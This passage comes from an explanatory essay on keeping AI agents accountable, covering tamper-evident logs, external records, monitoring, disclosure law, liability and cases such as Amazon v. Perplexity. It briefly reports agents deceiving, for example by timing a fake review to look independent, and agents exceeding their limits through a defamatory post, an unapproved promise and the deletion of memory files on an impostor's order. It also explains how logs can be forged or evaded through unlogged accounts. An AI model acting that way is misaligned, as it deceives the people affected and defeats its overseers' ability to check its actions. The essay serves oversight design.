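| **1** | Appeal sent to member 14, approved by Ana | 0000 | 7c1e |
| **2** | Heaters promised to member 52, no approval | 7c1e | b390 |
| **3** | Reminder sent to member 80, approved by Ana | b390 | 52fa |

Someone could try to blame Ana by changing "no approval" in entry 2 to "approved by Ana". A checking program would then recompute the hash of entry 2 and get d8a7, which doesn't match the recorded b390. The forger could replace b390 with d8a7, but entry 3 would still record b390 as the previous hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log with a program that checks the chain from the start and reports the first break.

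The forger can also put d8a7 into entry 3 and recompute that entry's hash, which becomes 0e6b. All three entries then agree. The forgery is detectable only if someone else recorded the original last hash, 52fa. The same is true if the forger deletes entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

The agent therefore must not hold the only copy. Ana's software could send the latest hash to her phone every hour, or to a storage service that doesn't allow changes. The agent Ash deleted its own memory files when someone posing as its owner told it to, and it could have deleted a log stored beside them too. The operator can also have something to hide. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people who check a log kept on the operator's systems still have to trust the operator.

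### Emails that never reached the log

Hash chains protect the entries in a log but can't reveal an action that was never logged. In another of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

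Zhao proves this by comparing two possible weeks. In both, Ana's agent logs the same three approved emails, but in one it also sends a fourth, unapproved email and doesn't log it. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries either way, so no analysis of that log can establish that Ana approved every email the agent sent. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they too are the same in both weeks.

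A single email that the agent sent can disprove the claim if a complete record of approvals has no approval for it. To confirm the claim, Ana needs a complete record of the agent's emails kept by someone other than the agent, such as her mail provider. She can then compare that record with the agent's log, looking for emails that the agent didn't log and for logged emails that it never sent.

Zhao also reports a small experiment in which other researchers removed or invented 28 entries in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of the changes, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

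The fourth email in Zhao's example remains unexplained because people and the agent share the account. A log kept by Ana's provider is therefore much more useful once her agent has its own credential.

Few agents came with records like these in early 2026. *Right to History* (2026) examined several agent frameworks, the software kits used to build agents, and found that they offered permissions and approval settings but no lasting record that an outsider could verify. Two drafts soon proposed ways to fill this gap. In *AIVS*, Stone (2026) proposed packing the record of a whole session into one file that a recipient can check with ordinary software. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) would combine records from the user, the agent and the outside service into a single trail. A single file is easy to send to an investigator, but on its own it has the weakness Zhao describes, since nothing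 in it reveals a missing email.

### Watching live and reading afterwards

A monitor examines each action as it happens and can stop it, while people can only use a log to work out what has already happened. Chan and colleagues stress that monitoring doesn't require storing anything. They compare it to a filter that deletes harmful messages in a chat service that keeps no history. A law firm that won't let an outside company keep its documents might still accept such monitoring.

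A monitor has to decide immediately, so it works best with clear rules. It can detect an email to an address that isn't on Ana's list, or an 81st email in a day. It also has to be able to intervene. Yue noticed what her agent was doing within minutes, but for a while she couldn't stop it. The AISI evaluation of July 2026 had no live monitoring, and three days passed before anyone noticed.

Other problems emerge only over many messages. Each email to a member might be acceptable on its own, even as the series grows more insistent. The agent might also tell every member that "most of your neighbours have signed" on Monday, when hardly anyone had. Someone reading the log on Friday can compare that claim with Monday's signature count. Ana could then add a rule that the monitor checks any such claim against the current count.

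*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends combining the two, with automatic alerts based on the logs. However, an alert triggered after an email is sent can only help prevent later emails.

### Do logs show why an agent acted?

The entry for the heater promise shows what the agent did but not why. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) argues that a log should also record the agent's reasons, and the Singapore Consensus calls for developers to keep the plans an agent rejected. Such records can help investigators. In the July 2026 evaluation, they learned from the model's reasoning that it had timed a fake review to look independent, which they could only have suspected from the posts alone.

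A model's written reasoning is part of its output, and it may leave out or misstate what led to an action. An investigator should check it against what the agent did.

Often Ana only needs to know whether the promise followed from something she wrote, from a member's email or from neither, not why the agent made it. The same question remains open for MJ Rathbun, whose public activity record shows when the account was active but not whether its operator had sent an order. A complete list of the operator's messages, held by someone other than the operator, would probably have settled it without any record of the model's reasoning.

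### Private data in the log

Members who write about the boiler may mention an illness, a new baby or unpaid rent. A full log of the agent's mail would store a second copy of these details. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents handle much of a person's life, information about the agent amounts to information about the person, which governments or companies could use for surveillance.

For most purposes, Ana can log only the hash of an email and compare it with the original if a dispute arises. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that keeps the private content in encrypted form and erases it after a set period. The log entry stays, and the chain still passes its checks because it covers only a hash of the content. Hashing protects long messages better than short ones, because anyone who suspects that a member's reply was just "yes" can compute the hash of "yes" and see whether it matches.

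A log can also show different parts to different people. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that someone affected by an agent's action should see only that action, the claimed basis for it, who is responsible and how to get a remedy. Member 52 could then learn that nobody had approved the heater promise, without seeing what his neighbours wrote.

Deleting records early can destroy evidence needed when harm is discovered later. If Ana erases the text of her agent's emails in January and member 52 sends her the bill for his heater in March, she can prove that the agent wrote to him but perhaps not what it promised. Some laws require organisations to keep certain logs for a minimum time.

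### Who reads 400 entries?

Agents can record their actions far more thoroughly than human assistants do, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that they work at a speed and scale that traditional monitoring can't match. A user who gets so many approval prompts that they stop reading them is unlikely to read hundreds of log entries.

A program can check them for her, at least for rules that depend on recorded fields. It can list every email that was sent without approval, went to someone outside the members' list, or appears in the provider's record but not the agent's. If the campaign went well, the list will be short or empty.

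Tone is harder for a program to judge, but Ana can check it by reading a random sample of the emails. If 20 of the 400 emails contain a threat, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them by reading 20 emails, and about a 94% chance by reading 50. If only one email contains a threat, reading 50 gives her a one-in-eight chance of finding it, and she would probably hear about it first from the member who received it.

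### Accounts the agent opened itself

Ana's mail provider can't record what her agent does on an account it has opened elsewhere. If the agent signs up for another mail service and writes to the members as an invented neighbour, the provider's log will show nothing wrong. The agent's own log might include the second account, but only if the software recorded everything the agent did.

To catch this, the software has to log the agent's actions at a point the agent can't avoid. Ana's software could control a single gateway for all the agent's internet traffic and block new sign-ups unless she agrees. AISI's security team found the agents' activity in July 2026 through general monitoring of this kind, not through any service the agents were using. A strict gateway would inconvenience Ana little, because a petition agent hardly needs more than a mail server, but a research agent that has to visit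 thousands of websites is much harder to confine.

Nian and colleagues describe a way to identify which agent wrote a passage using only the text and a key. The method adds a faint statistical pattern to a model's choice of words, which someone with the key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it could attribute only about 21% to 24% of the text to individual agents, which is far too little to establish who wrote a message. The pattern also has to be set up before the agent writes anything.

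These measures help an operator who wants to know what the agent is doing, but the operator of MJ Rathbun could have switched off a gateway running on the same machine as the agent.

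## Who must disclose and who is responsible

Operators and services mostly adopt identity credentials, approval steps and logs by choice. The law can require disclosure and record-keeping, and it can make someone pay for the harm an agent causes. Suppose Ana's agent promises member 52 a heater in an email signed "Ana". Whether anyone had to tell him that an agent wrote the email is a separate legal question from who has to pay for the heater. Disclosing the agent wouldn't excuse a false promise, and an email can be lawful without that disclosure.

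### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. For agents that communicate with people, the duty to disclose falls on the provider, the company or person that develops the agent and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The provider must design the agent so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, lists four conditions:

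- The product is an AI system.
- Its provider designed it for a genuine two-way exchange, not just to collect data or send automated responses.
- It communicates with people directly, not through a human intermediary.
- It communicates with natural persons, not only with other machines.

A mail assistant that can answer questions on its own probably meets all four conditions, even if Ana only uses it to send reminders, because the duty concerns the product's design. Her approval could matter for the third condition. If the product only writes drafts and Ana sends them herself, she is arguably the intermediary, and the messages she approves would need no label.

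The exception for obvious cases applies only when a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would notice that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission wants it read narrowly. An email sent from Ana's address and signed "Ana" gives a member no hint that an agent is involved, so the provider couldn't rely on the exception.

Agents are harder to design for than chatbots because they may deal with both websites and people. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, the Commission's draft guidelines proposed that an agent should disclose that it is an AI whenever its provider can't reliably predict whether it will meet a human. The final guidelines came out in July, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* confirms that the duty still covers agents.

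If the product adds a notice and Ana tells the agent to leave it out, she breaches no duty under Article 50. The provider is in a weaker position, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require providers to keep people "effectively and consistently informed", whoever uses the system. A notice that any user can remove with one sentence hardly does that. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

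Ana could have her own duty to disclose if she published something. Deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, must label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. An email to 200 named members is probably not "published", but an article about unsafe heating on the association's website might be. Purely personal use is exempt. The Commission counts an activity as professional if it brings regular economic benefit or belongs to a business or occupation, so an unpaid chair seems to be exempt. An incorporated association that ran the agent itself might not be, because an organisation's use is not personal.

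The labelling duty also doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance, and doesn't count a spelling check as review. By that standard, clicking "approve" on an unread draft wouldn't count either.

Article 50 separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks in generated text, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. These marks help software detect AI text, but member 52 learns nothing from them when he opens his mail. Breaches of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

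### California's bot law

California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, puts the duty to disclose on the person who uses a bot. Lawmakers wrote it with automated social media accounts in mind, though placing the duty on the user sounds better suited to Ana's case. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and so promote a sale or influence a vote in an election. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

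| What SB 1001 requires | Ana's agent, signing as "Ana" |
|---|---|
| **An automated account, with no person behind all or nearly all of its actions** | Doubtful, because Ana also writes from the account |
| **Contact on a public-facing website or application** | Doubtful, because private email is not public-facing |
| **Intent to mislead about the bot's identity** | Only if Ana wanted members to think she was writing |
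| **The aim of promoting a sale or influencing a vote in an election** | No, a petition to a landlord is neither |

So the law almost certainly doesn't apply to her. It wouldn't apply to the fake reviewer in the AISI evaluation either, since the agent wasn't selling anything or seeking votes. The commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas would be much closer to what the law was written for if any of them had tried to influence a Californian election.

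The intent requirement creates another gap. If Ana told the agent nothing about signatures and it answered "yes" when a member asked whether he was talking to her, the member was misled, but no person intended to mislead him. The AI Act avoids this problem by regulating the product's design. But neither law requires that the recipient be told whether the user permitted the message.

### Legal duties to keep logs

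The AI Act also requires logs, though only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

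These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

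An ordinary mail agent may never come under these rules, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and the list of high-risk purposes includes influencing how people vote but not sending mail. A company that sold an agent for persuading voters would therefore need to build in logging, but not if the agent were sold for persuading tenants to sign a petition. If Ana used her mail agent to rank job applicants, she could take on the provider's duties herself, because she would be giving it a high-risk purpose.

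Even a compliant log might not settle the dispute over the heater, because Article 12 doesn't require a field showing who approved an email. It describes what the records should make possible, and lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features.

### When a message binds the user

Ana never approved the promise to member 52, but she may still have to keep it. US law on acting through others, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. It has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

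If the helper were human, the heater promise would fail the first test, because nothing Ana said suggested that she wanted to buy heaters. It might pass the second, because she had let the helper answer members from the chair's address, and an association might believably offer one heater during a breakdown. A promise of heaters for the whole building would be much less believable, and a careful member would question it. A member would also have less excuse for relying on a message that began "I am Ana's AI assistant and can't approve spending".

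These rules don't fit software exactly, because a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. Legal agency is a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act for the principal and owes her loyalty. The *Restatement* treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. When an AI agent signs as "Ana", the member thinks he is dealing with Ana herself, so a court could skip apparent authority, treat the message as Ana's own words, and ask what a reasonable reader would take them to mean.

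Either route can bind her even if she never read the email. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets automated systems form a contract even if no one reviewed their actions. Member 52 offered nothing in return, however, and a contract normally needs an exchange. He would probably have to argue that he bought the heater in reasonable reliance on the promise. Whether the association or Ana personally would then owe him the money depends on the association's rules about what a chair can commit it to.

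Treating software as an instrument affects who bears the loss. A human helper who exceeds her authority can be liable to the person she misled, but Ana's program has no money and cannot be sued, so the loss falls on Ana, the member or the company behind the product. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who got wrong information about refunds from its website chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

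Ana can also make an unauthorised promise binding afterwards. If she finds it in the log and tells the member to go ahead, she has ratified it. If she says nothing but knows he is about to buy, a court could treat her silence as consent.

### An attack the operator didn't order or read

Contract rules don't help someone like Scott Shambaugh, who never dealt with MJ Rathbun's operator and whose complaint would be about false statements. Under US defamation law, he would have to show that someone was at least negligent in publishing a false statement of fact about him to others, and that it harmed his reputation. Much of the agent's post would fail this test. Calling him insecure or protective of a "little fiefdom" is probably opinion, which the law protects unless it implies false facts. The details he says the agent invented are more likely to pass.

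If the operator's account is true, they neither wrote the post nor saw it before it appeared. That isn't a complete defence, because negligent publication can be enough for liability. Shambaugh could argue that the operator was negligent in delegating the work with so little supervision. The operator could reply that nobody had seen an agent do this before. That was plausible in February 2026, but an operator who did the same today could hardly say it.

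The operator's ignorance would be a stronger defense if a court considered Shambaugh a public figure. Shambaugh would then have to prove that the operator knew the claims were false or had serious doubts about them, which is hard to prove about someone who hasn't read the post. This creates a bad incentive, since operators who read every draft take on more legal risk than those who don't. But Shambaugh has a good case for being a private person, because a defendant can't turn someone into a public figure by attacking him and then pointing to the publicity.

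The operator's position worsened once they learned of the reaction and left the post online. An old rule makes people liable as publishers if they know of a defamatory notice on property they control and unreasonably fail to remove it. Courts developed the rule for physical property such as walls, and it is uncertain whether it applies to an agent's blog. But the operator could presumably have taken the post down in minutes.

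### Operator, developer or platform

The argument for holding operators responsible is that they choose the task, the tools and how closely to supervise. They can prevent much of the harm with little effort, for instance by requiring approval for any post about a named person. Lawmakers could go further and treat operators like employers, who are liable for what their employees do in the course of their work even when the employer wasn't careless. Operators would then no longer benefit from failing to monitor their agents. But this rule would be hard on Ana, who set clear limits and can't inspect the model that exceeded them.

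The developer knows how often its models exceed their instructions and can correct a fault for every user at once. It is also easier to find than the operator and better able to pay. But it can't predict what an operator will ask for, and MJ Rathbun ran on models from several companies, so it might be impossible to establish whose model wrote the attack. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the developer after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had embezzled money. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, and OpenAI had warned users about errors, but readers of an agent's blog post may never see such a warning.

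Europe's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and should apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It would help someone if a defective agent injured them or destroyed their data, but it doesn't cover damage to reputation.

A platform such as GitHub can remove an attack quickly. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and an agent's operator counts as a user. Without that protection, platforms would have reason to delete all complaints about named people, even true ones, because they can't investigate them all. Developers may have more trouble relying on Section 230 because their own models generate the words.

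It seems fairest to hold the operator responsible by default, and the developer responsible if the agent broke a clear limit the operator had set. MJ Rathbun's operator would then be responsible for the attack, and the company behind Ana's agent would be responsible for an email to someone who wasn't on her list. The heater promise falls between these cases because Ana gave no instructions about replies.

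### Amazon v. Perplexity

The US court dispute that deals most directly with unidentified agents is about shopping. Perplexity's Comet web browser has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from the parts of the site that need a login. An agent could identify itself in its user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to every site it visits. Perplexity chose not to include this identifier, which would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

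Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was hiding the agent. Amazon (2025) had told Perplexity in a letter that this interfered with its efforts to manage security risks. Amazon also complained that the Assistant served customers worse, for example by not offering to add an item to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block a competitor whose agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

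On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on an earlier case in which a company kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. An appeals court suspended the ban while it considered the case.

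The appeal was about who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Perplexity argued that its computers therefore never enter Amazon's, and compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a delivery address. Amazon argued that a browser only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. It said the Assistant's actions are therefore Perplexity's.

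On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026), writing for three judges, reasoned that the CFAA applies to access by a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it is the customer who enters Amazon's site, with the tool's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

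The decision doesn't create a general right to send unidentified agents anywhere. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does, and whether, on different facts, it might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers itself. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* takes the ruling to mean that developers aren't automatically responsible for their agents' activity. That is right for the CFAA, but it can't yet be extended to an agent's defamatory posts or broken promises.

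Amazon soon tried those other routes, filing an amended complaint in September that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, did not decide whether Perplexity did anything wrong, but it dismissed part of the complaint and let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

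Amazon made the same demand of Meta in September, when it blocked the assistant Muse. Its spokesperson said that agents buying things for customers should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision not to take part. The first of these demands is much easier to defend than the second. An honest user-agent string takes a developer almost no effort to add and would give Amazon a record of which purchases an agent made. The second demand gives Amazon, which sells AI agents of its own, the power to exclude rivals that its customers have chosen. As long as identifying an agent means losing access, developers have a strong reason not to identify theirs.

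### Finding the operator

Perplexity and Meta are easy to find, but a right to sue an agent's operator is of little use if nobody knows who the operator is. In the United States, the target of an anonymous attack can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the website to hand over any information it has about the writer. Courts usually want some evidence first that the claim has merit, and want the writer to have a chance to object. But the website may have only an email address and an IP address, and an agent with its own accounts may have supplied both.

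One proposal is to register agents much as cars are registered with number plates. Each agent would display an identifier, and somebody would hold the operator's name and release it only under a legal order. The scheme could use the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed. Companies that sell access to models are obvious candidates to hold the names, because they already have customers' payment details. If a company had kept its records, it could also search them for the text of an attack and see which customer's agent had produced it.

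The main objection is that the people most likely to cause trouble on purpose can avoid these controls. They can run a model with public weights on their own computer, so no company has a payment record or a copy of the text. They can also leave the agent unregistered or give a false name. Chan and colleagues anticipated agents that people run themselves, and suggested that companies supplying computing power and online tools could set conditions for using those services. A locally run agent doesn't need rented computing power, but it does need somewhere to publish its text.

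Traceability could still work for careless operators, who probably outnumber malicious ones and have less reason to hide. MJ Rathbun's operator used commercial models, so several companies presumably had records that could have helped identify the operator. An operator who expected to be identified might also have checked the agent's blog more often.

A compulsory scheme would have to protect people with good reasons to stay anonymous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in a case about a woman who had opposed a school tax. A tenant who uses an agent to criticise her landlord, for example, could bring the same challenge against a law that made every operator publish their name. A sealed register of names that only a court can open would be easier to defend.
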